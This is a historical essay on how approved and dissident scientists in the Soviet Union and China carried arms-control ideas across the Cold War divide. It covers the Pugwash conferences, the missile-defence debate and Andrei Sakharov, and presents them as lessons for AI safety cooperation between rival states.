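# Scientists inside authoritarian states as channels for AI safety cooperation

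## What scientists in closed states can carry abroad, and how states control them

Governments that compete over a dangerous technology have sometimes learned about its risks through each other's scientists. Soviet and American physicists met for much of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons, Chinese weapons designers joined such talks in 1988, and Chinese and Western researchers now meet to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. In each case, some participants came from a closed state, where the ruling party or leader controls travel, publication and organisation, so scientists need permission for foreign contact. Can scientists under these controls still spread safety norms between countries?

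A safety norm is a shared expectation that people will limit, test or handle a dangerous technology in a certain way, such as the expectation that no country will explode nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Proposed AI safety norms mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One of the main fears behind them is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A channel is a person or group through whom information, arguments or working methods pass between experts or governments of rival states.

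### What passes, and through whom

Four quite different things can travel through a channel, and a state that welcomes one of them may punish another:

- Facts about a hazard. Scientists at the Pugwash conferences, a series of East–West meetings that began in 1957, shared data on radioactive fallout from hydrogen bomb tests, as Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, recount.
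- Arguments about policy. In 1959 the American physicist Leo Szilard sent the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev a paper on nuclear deterrence by way of a Soviet academician.
- Technical methods. In Geneva in 1958, Soviet, American and British scientists agreed on ways to police a ban on nuclear tests.
- Public dissent. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982, and *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, treats the letters as a critique of Soviet science diplomacy from within.

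Politics has affected even technical methods, which look like the easiest of these to keep separate from it. New test data soon exposed loopholes in the 1958 scheme, and Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who led the American side in follow-up talks in 1959, later called the attempt to separate science from politics "essentially a failure". Wang (2019) explains the failure in *Controlled Exchanges*, a history of American and Chinese talks on nuclear arms. Whenever the delegates disagreed, the Soviet scientists argued that verification (checking that the other party keeps a commitment) would be easier than the Americans believed, and each side's position suited its own government.

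Most Soviet and Chinese participants in such meetings were approved scientists, who had official permission to deal with foreigners and reported back afterwards. Dissident scientists, who publicly oppose state policy, can say things that no delegation would, but they usually give up the access to officials that makes approved scientists worth talking to. A go-between organisation often chooses the guests, finds the money and keeps the discussion private. Two such organisations were Pugwash and the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences set up in 1980 for private talks with foreign scientists.

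Diplomats call this kind of meeting a track two dialogue, in which unofficial experts from different countries discuss policy, often with their governments' knowledge. Panofsky, who chaired CISAC, told Chinese scientists in 1988 that its meetings had no official status but that it kept the US government fully informed about them. The word "unofficial" fit the Soviet side even less well. Kraft and colleagues cite a political scientist who doubted in 1971 that Pugwash always counted as non-governmental, because communist states sent official delegations.

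Scholars also use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and its remedies, and whose advice governments seek. The term fits poorly when experts act under instruction, because a Soviet delegate who agreed with an American one might have been persuaded or might have been ordered to agree. Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash had more in common with an international non-governmental organisation.

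### The Soviet system of permission

The Soviet Academy of Sciences was the national body of leading scientists and ran research institutes. It was also a state institution, and its officers answered to the Communist Party. A separate ministry, given the deliberately dull name Medium Machine Building, oversaw nuclear weapons work.

Soviet scientists needed permission from the top leadership for important foreign contacts. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher, 2020) describes the process using the records of the Soviet Pugwash Committee. Before the first Pugwash conference, in July 1957, the Presidium of the party's Central Committee approved a delegation of four. Three were scientists from the Academy, led by its chief scientific secretary, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, travelled as a translator and monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service.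 For the second conference, in 1958, twelve pages of directives required the delegates to open with the achievement of the Sputnik satellites, press for an end to nuclear tests, and maintain that peaceful nuclear installations endangered nobody. Each trip was followed by a report, in which it helped to stress that the delegation had kept to the party line. When Moscow hosted the conference in 1960, the Soviet delegates also promoted positions that matched their party guidelines, according to *The 1960 Pugwash Conference in Moscow* (Petrova, 2025, in Russian).

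Lower-ranking scientists faced pettier controls. Alexander Grin, a Soviet scientist, told the oral history archive Centropa that a commission of the district party committee reviewed travellers' biographies and quizzed them on communist doctrine. Abroad, they had to walk in groups of three or more. At a conference in Germany, foreign colleagues wanted Grin to chair an international working group, which required the Central Committee's permission. He could not tell them that, so he feigned reluctance, and they elected him anyway. The delegation's interpreter, a KGB informer, reported that he had refused "indistinctly", and the authorities stopped his travel for six or seven years. He was allowed to travel again with the help of his former supervisor, who chaired the commission that allocated the Academy's apartments and could therefore put pressure on its foreign department. This is one man's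 memory, but it shows how a scientist could lose years of foreign contact over a formality, even when no secrets or dissent were involved.

The Soviet government could also cut off contact for reasons that had nothing to do with the scientists. In the summer of 1960, during the trial of Francis Gary Powers, the American pilot whose spy plane the Soviets had shot down, the government expelled six Western exchange participants and the Academy postponed visits by Americans. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* reports that during the Czechoslovak crisis of 1967–68 the government let an exchange with the US Atomic Energy Commission lapse for two years. Supervision of scientists outlasted the Soviet Union. In 2001 an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences ordered its researchers to report their foreign contacts, including grants and laboratory visits, according to the Los Angeles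 Times article *Move to Restore Soviet-Style Controls on Science Feared*.

The American physicist Victor Weisskopf, who took part in Pugwash, thought such delegates always represented their government's positions. He considered this useful, because people that close to power could pass a message on quickly. Lüscher finds that the scientists were loyal both to the party and to their foreign peers, and used the party's language to justify contacts they valued for their own sake. In June 1958 Topchiev and two heads of the Soviet nuclear programme wrote to Khrushchev to propose an unofficial meeting with American scientists, an idea Szilard had raised at Pugwash that spring. The party leadership approved within the month, though the meeting did not take place until 1960.

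Topchiev forwarded Szilard's 1959 paper to the party leadership, but warned that it amounted to a "cynical price list of cities" for mutual destruction. He advised against printing it in the Soviet Union because editors would have to attach a sharp rebuttal, which would offend a useful contact. Khrushchev did not answer. The argument had reached a handful of officials, with a hostile summary attached and no prospect of public debate. That may be enough for a norm that depends on a few leaders, but one that depends on thousands of engineers changing their habits would need a wider audience.

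### The Chinese version

China also has a state academy with its own research institutes and separate institutes for weapons, but its scientists started with a narrower set of foreign contacts. Hecker (2026), an American nuclear scientist, notes that China's nuclear researchers mostly studied and dealt with Soviet and Eastern Bloc colleagues until China and the Soviet Union fell out around 1960. Yet many of China's senior scientists had trained in Europe or the United States before the revolution or soon after it, and the government needed their old friendships. Wu (2023), reviewing *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, sees the relationship between these scientists and the state as the book's central tension.

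The physicist Zhou Peiyuan, who had a doctorate from Caltech, represented China at the Pugwash conferences. *Minding the Gap* (Barrett, 2020) shows that foreign relations officials selected and prepared him for each conference he attended between 1957 and 1960, and debriefed him afterwards. Beijing then lost interest, as officials judged that Soviet, American and British interests dominated the conferences. Zhou endorsed this view, although Barrett suspects that he did so because it was politically expedient. China did not answer formal invitations after 1960. In 1965 Dorothy Hodgkin, a British Nobel laureate in chemistry with friends in China, tried to bring the Chinese back through their ambassador in Ghana, and nearly succeeded. Goodwill among the scientists did little to change Beijing's decision, and no Chinese delegation returned to the conferences until 1985.

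Scientists needed further permission to discuss military subjects. When the US National Academy of Sciences first suggested talks on arms control, the Chinese Academy of Sciences replied that it was the wrong partner because it was formally a civilian body. The right partner was Zhu Guangya, a physicist and senior defence official who helped run the nuclear weapons complex. Even Zhu needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, before the dialogue with CISAC could open in 1988. He did not attend the sessions. Wang cites a colleague's later recollection that the Chinese participants reported to Zhu every night and that he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express.

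An American at that table was therefore also talking indirectly to Zhu. This made the conversation slower and stiffer, but it also meant that whatever the Americans said reached the person in charge by the end of the day. Scientists could still share real research under such conditions. A second review of *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* accepts the book's point that even conferences held for propaganda and networking gave the visitors chances to lecture on their own work.

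### Why the state needs these experts and distrusts them

A government gains credibility and knowledge, among other things, from a scientist who can speak to foreigners. In 1957 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, advised the party to use the growing movement of scientists against nuclear tests, because scientists' opinions carried such weight with the public. By mid-August the party had 198 scientists' signatures on a supporting statement, and in September it assembled more than 2,000 scientists and scholars in Moscow. After the Cultural Revolution had left Chinese science a decade or more behind, Chinese institutions invited American physicists for their expertise in computing and particle physics, and the Americans used the visits to bring up arms control.

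The same expert who knows things the state wants to keep secret also has friends abroad who would like to hear them. Kraft and colleagues point out that security services on both sides of the Iron Curtain watched nuclear scientists as potential subversives. Communist states could act on that suspicion more completely. In 1987 Politburo member Alexander Yakovlev told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union would let people who had applied to emigrate leave, except those who had worked on "military projects" (*Soviet Official Links Exit Visas to Key Research*, 1987). *Western Scietists Asks Soviets to Release Jewish Scientists* (1989), from the Jewish news agency JTA, reports that Western scientists were still pleading two years later for Jewish colleagues whom the authorities had long refused exit visas over allegedly sensitive knowledge. Even Sakharov, back from six years of internal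 exile, needed the government's agreement before he could attend a meeting in Washington (Time, *Soviet Union A Travel Permit for Sakharov*).

AI researchers present the state with a similar problem. Knowledge of how to build a frontier model has commercial and military value, and discussing how models fail can reveal how capable they are. But AI researchers mostly work in companies and universities, and many publish openly and have studied or worked abroad. A government cannot isolate them as it did bomb designers without damaging the research it wants.

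### Four questions, and the trouble with one of them

Four questions make the cases comparable: who permitted the contact, what passed through it (facts, policy arguments, technical methods or dissent), whether policy changed because of it, and what happened to the people involved. Permission and personal consequences usually leave some trace, such as a delegation list or a cancelled passport. What passed through the contact is harder to establish, but it often survives in papers and notes. The effect on policy is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what the government would have done if the scientists had stayed at home.

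The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere, shows how hard it is to judge scientists' influence on policy. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report that credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including this treaty. Evangelista (2023) reproduces the list in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. The report is valuable insider evidence, but it was written for the Academy's Presidium, which supervised the group, and Millionshchikov had good reason to make the work look productive. Historians generally give the credit to Khrushchev and President Kennedy, who rethought the Cold War after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Wang agrees but gives the scientists a share, because their discussions had clarified how to monitor a ban and so calmed exaggerated fears about its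 risks. Wang's reading seems fairer. It describes an indirect influence on the climate in which leaders decide, and Kraft and colleagues are likewise more confident that Pugwash had this kind of influence than that it moved policy directly.

Participants wrote much of the history, in the West as well as in the Soviet Union, and their accounts depended on the intended reader. The public statement from the 1960 Moscow conference described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", while the Soviet delegation's internal report described arguments and American accusations from the beginning. Neither account is neutral, because the organisers wanted to protect the conferences and the delegates wanted to show their superiors that they had argued hard.

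Archives can sometimes settle such matters. Matthew Evangelista recalls in an essay for H-Diplo/ISSF that he got into the files of the Academy, the Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry in Moscow. In *Unarmed Forces* he used Russian archives and interviews to argue that foreign scientists and activists were at times crucial in moderating Soviet policy. A dated memorandum that takes a foreigner's idea to the leadership before a decision, like Topchiev's of June 1958, is much better evidence than a memoir.

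There is far less evidence of this kind for China. In 1988 Panofsky and his colleagues began urging Chinese weapons scientists to give up "peaceful" nuclear explosions, the use of bombs for civil engineering. One of the Chinese scientists, He Zuoxiu, changed his mind, but insisted that his reason was concern about pollution, not Panofsky's argument. China dropped its demand for the right to such explosions when it joined two arms control treaties in the 1990s. Wang thinks the American argument or He's change of mind may have affected the decision, but that nobody can tell without fuller access to Chinese archives. Even the story of Zhu's nightly briefings came out only in 2012, in an article a colleague wrote after Zhu's death.

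## Pugwash and the Soviet change of mind on missile defence

The standard example of an idea that passed from Western scientists to the Soviet leadership is the counterintuitive claim that a country can make itself less safe by building defences against nuclear missiles. Leading Soviet scientists doubted this when American colleagues first put it to them in the early 1960s. American scientists then pressed the argument at the Pugwash conferences and in a smaller study group that grew out of them. In 1972 the Soviet government signed a treaty that gave up nearly all such defences.

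### From the manifesto to the first meeting

The conferences grew out of alarm over the hydrogen bomb. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific was far larger than expected and showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, killing one man. On 9 July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. The signatories warned of "universal peril" and called on scientists to "assemble in conference" (Kraft and Sachse, 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*).

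No Soviet scientist signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto. Russell had sent a draft to the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who gave a cautiously friendly reply and asked for a meeting to edit the text. Lüscher found that even this reply had gone through the Presidium of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Russell published the manifesto without the meeting.

In October 1956 Topchiev visited Russell in the Welsh village of Chirk to discuss the planned conference. Russell promised that participants would meet as scientists and keep disputed political questions off the agenda. He then asked Topchiev about the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days earlier. Topchiev replied that he could hardly judge, since he had no Soviet newspapers with him and the English ones contradicted each other.

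The organisers had hoped to meet in India, but the Suez crisis upset that plan. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, offered his estate in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and paid for the meeting. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came in July 1957, including the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan.

Later conferences kept much the same form. A small Continuing Committee chose whom to invite, and people came as individuals, at least in principle. For three to five days they argued in private about each other's papers and current disputes. Afterwards they published a statement of findings and recommendations, but did not disclose who had said what. A scientist could therefore try out an argument, or give one up, without having to defend doing so in public.

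The party had approved and briefed the Soviet participants, so they attended as individuals only in a limited sense. Their directives followed the diplomacy of the day. For the third conference, at Kitzbühel in Austria in September 1958, they were told to condemn American and British actions in the Middle East and to advertise Soviet science. Topchiev read out a telegram of welcome from Khrushchev, which some Western scientists took as proof that the Soviet group merely repeated its government's position. He afterwards gave the Academy of Sciences an account it would have liked to hear, in which his delegation persuaded these scientists that the telegram showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government.

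Supervision of the Soviet group loosened in the 1960s. Topchiev died in December 1962, and the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov took over the group in 1964. Its members then found more ways to set their own agendas. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study that tests the account in Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, reports that the government still monitored them but had less control over what they did by the time missile defence came up. American scientists also faced some restrictions. In the early 1960s, the State Department forbade members of a government advisory board on arms control from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, according to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019).

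### Paul Doty's study group

The conferences soon became too big for a long argument, with 175 delegates by 1962. The small private talks that Leo Szilard had proposed in 1958 began at the end of 1960, when some of the Soviet and American participants met separately and unofficially after the Pugwash conference in Moscow. This was the first session of what became the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group.

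Szilard was ill by then and had handed his correspondence with Topchiev to Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist. Doty was an unlikely choice to win Soviet trust, because the Soviet delegates had named him in their report on the Moscow conference as one of the Americans who kept provoking disputes. In the same report, they called the bilateral talks candid and valued the new contact, though two of them worried that the American government and press would interfere with it.

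The study group depended on Pugwash. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other place to discuss security policy and no personal ties to build on. Kubbig (1998) calls the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers" of the Cold War and the Vietnam War, but also finds that the conferences had limits. On missile defence, Rani concludes from Evangelista's evidence that the meetings outside the main conferences were crucial, because they gave the Americans enough time with the same few Soviets to change the Soviets' minds.

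### Why missile defence can make both sides less safe

An anti-ballistic missile, or interceptor, is a rocket designed to destroy an incoming nuclear missile. The American argument against these missiles had two parts, one about the arms race and one about behaviour in a crisis. The same invented numbers illustrate both.

Suppose countries A and B have 100 missiles each, with one warhead per missile. A surprise attack by either would destroy 60 of the other's missiles on the ground. If B attacked, A would have 40 left, and all 40 would reach B's cities. Both governments know this, so neither attacks.

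Now B puts 40 interceptors around its cities, and each can stop one warhead. A's 40 surviving missiles would all be intercepted. To be sure of landing 40 again, A needs 80 survivors, which requires 200 missiles, double the number it had. If the interceptors then fail, A's retaliation would land 80 warheads on B instead of 40. Because missiles take years to build, A will probably plan for the shield B might have by then and build even more.

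In a crisis, interceptors create a different problem because they give each side a reason to fire first. Suppose both countries have 40 interceptors and A has not yet built its extra missiles. If A fired all 100 of its missiles at B's cities, 60 would get through. If B fired first and destroyed 60 of them, B's interceptors would stop the other 40. Interceptors are little use against a full attack but very effective against a weakened reply, so both governments would know that waiting was dangerous.

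The argument about interceptors assumes that safety rests on deterrence, meaning that each side holds back because the other could still destroy it after being attacked. Szilard's 1959 paper on deterrence had already clashed with the Soviet government's declared aim of complete disarmament. The Soviet military still planned to strike first if it saw an American attack coming, so it would hardly have seen an advantage to the first strike as an objection. Soviet scientists therefore had to accept a good deal of unfamiliar American strategy before the argument made sense to them.

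Some Pugwash members thought this was a bad trade-off. Japanese participants, whose country had suffered two nuclear attacks, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In the 1960s they objected that the American and Soviet delegates took deterrence as their starting point.

### From the conference table to the treaty

American scientists developed these worries first, then made a concerted effort to persuade the Soviet side. In January 1964 Jack Ruina, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on the subject at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical at the time, but he was more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. Rani warns that sources differ on the delegation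 head's views.

Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion, with helping to change their government's mind, which took years. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and urged him to accept limits on missile defence. Kosygin refused, telling them that defence was moral and attack was not, and that anyone who wanted to limit weapons should begin with offensive missiles. The head of the Soviet Pugwash group had begun to change his mind three years earlier, but Kosygin either had not heard the argument or had not believed it.

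Soviet opinion was already divided. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them. The political leadership learned of the disagreement, and that December Soviet government officials attended a meeting of the study group. A few Soviet citizens, including Andrei Sakharov, had come to support limits without Pugwash, by reading American debates and thinking for themselves. Sakharov wrote to the leadership about missile defence in 1967.

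The American scientists also argued against missile defence at home. The Johnson administration conceded that no defence it could build would stop a full Soviet attack, but in 1967 it decided to deploy a smaller system, Sentinel, against China's few missiles. Many scientists who had advised earlier presidents opposed both Sentinel and its successor under President Nixon, Safeguard. Nixon, annoyed, announced that "science people stay out of politics". Four of these scientists nevertheless informally advised his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, while Kissinger negotiated with the Soviet Union. Wang reports that Doty led the four, who included Wolfgang Panofsky. Doty was thus discussing arms control with Soviet scientists while also advising the chief American negotiator.

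The two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972, together with an agreement on offensive missiles. The treaty forbade either country to defend its whole territory. Each could have two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, and in 1974 they cut this to one site each. Nearly all the cities on both sides stayed undefended, as the Americans had argued they should. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

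### How much the scientists had to do with it

The claim that Pugwash influenced the treaty depends on three others: that American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists, that Soviet scientists persuaded Soviet leaders, and that the leaders would not otherwise have agreed to the limits. The evidence for each is weaker than for the one before.

There is good evidence for the first. Besides the two Americans' recollections of 1964, there is a letter that a committee of Soviet scientists sent to the Federation of American Scientists in 1983. The federation's chairman at the time describes it in Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms-Control Advisers*. The committee gave American physicists much of the credit for persuading their senior Soviet colleagues, in the late 1960s, that missile defence was futile and would set off an arms race. President Reagan had just announced a new missile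 defence programme, so the committee had a motive for reminding Americans of their old opinion. But Soviet scientists had little reason to invent a story in which foreigners changed their seniors' minds.

The second link depends largely on access. Soviet Pugwash members, or the senior scientists they worked under, knew Brezhnev, Kosygin and the members of the commission that handled arms control. Evangelista shows that the scientists had chances to make their case at key moments, but there is little direct evidence that they took them. Soviet decisions on arms control were so secret that this lack of evidence proves little either way. When Soviet officials came to negotiate, they used the American argument both in public and in private talks. Evangelista takes this as a sign that someone had explained it to the leaders, but Rani points out that the officials may simply have used language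 the Americans would like.

In his 1972 draft report to the Academy's Presidium, which Evangelista quotes, Millionshchikov explained Pugwash's influence by saying that it brought together "people who know the problems well" and who could unofficially inform their governments. He credited Pugwash with the treaties on missile defence, offensive missiles, nuclear testing, the spread of nuclear weapons and weapons on the seabed, and with the Biological Weapons Convention. Because the list covers almost every major arms agreement of the previous decade, it is weak evidence that Pugwash influenced any one of them. The report is better evidence that by 1972 a Soviet scientist could present bringing foreign ideas into Soviet policy as an achievement, since Millionshchikov expected the Academy to find the claim believable.

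At the third link the rival explanations come in, and there are several:

- Cost. The arms race weighed more heavily on the smaller Soviet economy, and interceptors were an expensive part of it.
- Parity. By about 1970 the two arsenals were roughly equal, which made limits easier for both governments to accept.
- The leaders' own interests. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control agreement of some kind with Washington.
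- Doubts about the technology. Soviet missile defence projects had gone badly, and the leaders may have concluded that they were giving up something that would never work.
- American officials. Soviet leaders heard the argument from McNamara and later from American negotiators, and would have heard it without any scientists.

Soviet strategy was also moving in a helpful direction. During the 1960s the emphasis shifted from striking first to being able to strike back, and much of the pressure for this came from the military. The president of the Soviet Academy argued for deterrence at one important meeting on offensive forces, and he would have talked about arms control with Pugwash members, but they were probably not responsible for the whole shift.

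Cost and parity explain why Soviet leaders wanted some agreement, but not why they gave up a weapon that Kosygin had defended warmly in 1967. Doubts about the technology might explain it. If the leaders' technical advisers had all lost faith in interceptors, the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty, and the scientists' strategic argument hardly mattered. If the leaders still had hopes for the technology, as Evangelista believes, they needed a reason to give it up, and the scientists' argument is the most likely one. Rani finds the two possibilities about equally likely. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with Rani's conclusion that the case proves such dialogues can have "very large effects". A reader of the study made a similar objection. The record supports an even chance that the scientists made a decisive difference to leaders who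 already leaned towards a deal.

The treaty itself probably brought more diplomatic than military benefit. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defence against a full attack by the other. But the treaty was part of the first arms control package the two countries had negotiated between themselves, and the package left each with a better idea of what the other's missiles were for.

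The Soviet political system made this route possible. Evangelista notes that respect for scientists gave them privileged access to the leadership in Moscow, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for a hearing. His earlier article, *The paradox of state strength* (1995), found that campaigners for disarmament could promote their ideas more freely after the Soviet system opened up in 1989, but had less success getting them adopted.

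### The Geneva talks, where science followed policy

The technical talks on a nuclear test ban in Geneva in 1958 and 1959 are the best reason to doubt that Pugwash changed Soviet scientists' minds about missile defence. Panofsky came away from them convinced that each delegation's technical opinions followed its government's interest. If he was right, Soviet scientists may have changed their minds only when ordered to.

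Documentary evidence supports his impression. That same summer, the Academy's Presidium instructed the Soviet delegates to a Pugwash conference in Baden, Austria, to rebut the "unjustified objections" of the Americans and British, including that control measures would not work well enough. The delegates therefore had their answer to a physics question, whether a monitoring system can detect an explosion, before they left Moscow.

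The American scientists' advice was also partly political. In 1958 President Eisenhower's science advisers recommended a test ban partly because it would freeze the American lead in weapons design. One of them, the physicist Herbert York, objected that scientists were not competent to decide whether a ban was in the national interest. Jerome Wiesner, another adviser, agreed, but said that nobody else was an expert on arms control either. By July 1960 the advisers had lost their early hope of a technical solution and told Eisenhower he would have to make "a purely political decision".

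Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash, thought informal talks might do better than formal ones. On 5 January 1960 he wrote to Topchiev to propose a Pugwash meeting in Geneva that would help settle the technical disagreements. Files that Evangelista found show that the proposal followed the usual route. The Academy's president and a colleague asked the Central Committee on 26 January for permission to send a delegation. The Committee's Secretariat, which could decide the matter, took it up on 23 February, seven weeks after Rotblat's letter.

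Panofsky later said that the 1963 treaty's ban on tests in outer space rested "heavily" on the 1959 Geneva talks, which had dealt with how to detect such tests. Scientists who argue for their governments can still establish what instruments can detect, and diplomats can use those findings later.

The missile defence case also differs from Geneva in a way that supports the scientists' claim. In Geneva nobody said anything awkward for his own side, but on missile defence American scientists opposed systems their own government was building, and a leading Soviet scientist contradicted a Soviet military man in front of foreigners. Moscow may have staged that quarrel, or wanted both views aired while it made up its mind. But people who argue against their own side's weapons are more likely to mean it than people who recite their government's position.

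### The charge that Pugwash served Soviet propaganda

Critics in the United States saw Pugwash as a Soviet instrument from the beginning. At the start of the 1960s Senator Thomas Dodd issued a report that called the conferences "communist conclaves" and the American participants unwitting dupes, as Rubinson recounts in his history of the American group. Eaton, who had paid for three of the first five conferences, added to the suspicion by being publicly friendly with Khrushchev and accepting the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960.

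The critics were right about Soviet intentions, since the party leadership stated in its directives that it wanted the conferences for propaganda. But Soviet hardliners accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism, and others said the CIA controlled the American group. Rubinson calls the CIA story false and finds that the American members spent much more time discussing it than they spent on the charge of communism.

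The leaders of Pugwash responded mostly with caution. They insisted that the organisation was politically neutral, cut their ties with Eaton, and were wary of the word "peace" because Western readers associated it with Soviet campaigns. Kraft and Sachse add that senior British and American members tried to invite Western scientists from both left and right, including some with links to the political establishment. This did little to satisfy the critics.

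The history of missile defence is a better reply than any of these to the charge that Pugwash only spread Soviet views. Soviet scientists took home an American theory that conflicted with their government's stated policy and its military's plans. The propaganda value of the conferences may even have helped, since it gave the party a reason to keep sending the same people back.

The accusations encouraged President Johnson to cut the connections between Pugwash scientists and the American government. The American group, which was always short of money, found it increasingly hard to influence policy. For part of the 1960s, the Soviet members of Pugwash probably had better access to their leaders than the American members had to theirs.

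## Andrei Sakharov: from weapons adviser to exiled dissident

Andrei Sakharov could reach the Soviet leadership directly, without going through Pugwash. He joined the hydrogen bomb project in 1948, supplied several of its key ideas and entered the Academy of Sciences in 1953, aged 32. For years afterwards he could send a note to the head of the government and, in an emergency, reach him by telephone. He used this access to argue for limits on weapons, mostly without success. He lost it in 1968, when one of his essays appeared abroad without permission. After that he had millions of foreign readers, but Soviet leaders hardly listened to him until Mikhail Gorbachev brought him back from exile.

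### The insider

The first issue Sakharov took up was nuclear fallout. The American physicist Edward Teller had persuaded President Eisenhower that more testing would lead to "clean" hydrogen bombs, which would produce hardly any fallout. In December 1957 the Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii objected in a Soviet journal that even a clean bomb releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. This radioactive form of carbon gets into every living thing and takes 5,700 years to decay by half. Six months later, Sakharov estimated in the same journal how many people the carbon-14 would harm.

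Sakharov estimated the combined yield of all nuclear tests so far at 50 megatons, or 50 million tons of TNT. He expected the world's population to reach 30 billion, and assumed that harm rises in proportion to the dose, however small. On these assumptions, carbon-14 from the tests would seriously harm about 40 people a year at first. A carbon-14 atom lasts about 8,200 years on average, so the total would be roughly 330,000 people (40 × 8,200).

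In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, the American physicist Frank von Hippel (2022) rechecked Sakharov's figures. Scaled up to the 440 megatons that all countries had exploded in the atmosphere by 1980, Sakharov's estimate becomes about 3 million victims. Modern figures for dose and risk give 1.3 to 5.2 million. Sakharov was partly lucky, since he assumed too large a population and too low a risk of cancer, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Nobody will be able to distinguish the victims from the far larger number of people who fall ill for other reasons.

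Khrushchev had just announced a halt to Soviet tests, and the article suited him, so he endorsed its publication. The US government had the journal translated, but nobody in the West had heard of Sakharov, and nobody there publicly took notice of the article. Western ideas did influence Sakharov, who wrote in an autobiographical essay in The New York Review of Books that statements by Albert Schweitzer and the American chemist Linus Pauling had helped make him feel responsible for fallout.

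His advice was less welcome when the government wanted to test. In 1958 one of his memoranda prompted Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the nuclear project, to travel to Yalta and ask Khrushchev to call off that year's tests, but Khrushchev refused. In the summer of 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of atomic scientists to prepare a new series in support of his policy on Berlin. Sakharov passed him a note warning that new tests would undermine the test ban talks and speed up the arms race. Khrushchev responded in a speech at dinner, saying that Sakharov was a good scientist but that on foreign policy he should "leave it to us, who are specialists in this tricky business".

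In 1962 the weapons ministry planned a powerful test that Sakharov considered technically useless. He fought it for weeks, threatened to resign, and telephoned Khrushchev, who was in Ashkhabad. By the time one of Khrushchev's advisers spoke to Sakharov the next day, the ministry had moved the test forward and the aircraft had delivered the bomb.

He may have had more success that year with a proposal for the test ban talks, which were stuck on how to monitor underground explosions. A friend suggested that the treaty could leave these out and ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were the ones that spread fallout. Sakharov took the idea to the minister in charge of the weapons programme, who was staying at a sanatorium with a deputy foreign minister. The 1963 treaty took this form.

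Sakharov claimed only that his initiative might have helped. Von Hippel writes more confidently that this time the leadership listened, but he relies on Sakharov's memoirs. Eisenhower had already made a similar proposal, which Moscow had not wanted, so the idea was not new to Soviet officials. Sakharov could add a leading bomb designer's opinion that it deserved another look, in the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. It probably also helped that, unlike his earlier requests, this one let the weapons programme keep testing.

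### The essay of 1968

By 1967 Sakharov was also writing to the leadership about political prisoners. In February he asked Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, to release four young people arrested for circulating uncensored writing. The authorities halved his salary and took away one of his posts, according to *The Turning Point*, part of sakharov.space's online history of his life. He remained deputy scientific director of the weapons laboratory.

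In July he wrote to Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, advising the leadership to accept an American proposal that both countries stop building missile interceptors. His widow, Elena Bonner (1999), recalled in *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense* that he would have allowed a small missile defence system, enough to stop one or a few missiles from an outlaw regime.

With the letter he enclosed an article on the subject and asked for permission to publish it in a Soviet newspaper. According to *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*, a web history by the American Institute of Physics, he hoped it would help scientists in the West who, "under favorable conditions", could "curb their 'hawks'", and he thought such scientists had helped to prepare the 1963 treaty. The plan was sensible, because American opponents of missile defence would have had an easier time at home if a Soviet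 weapons designer had agreed with them in print. Sakharov was in effect volunteering as an approved channel, with an argument he believed served Soviet interests. The leadership told him the manuscript was unsuitable for publication, but it turned up in *Political Diary*, a secret periodical he described as something like samizdat (uncensored writing that readers typed out and passed on) for higher officials.

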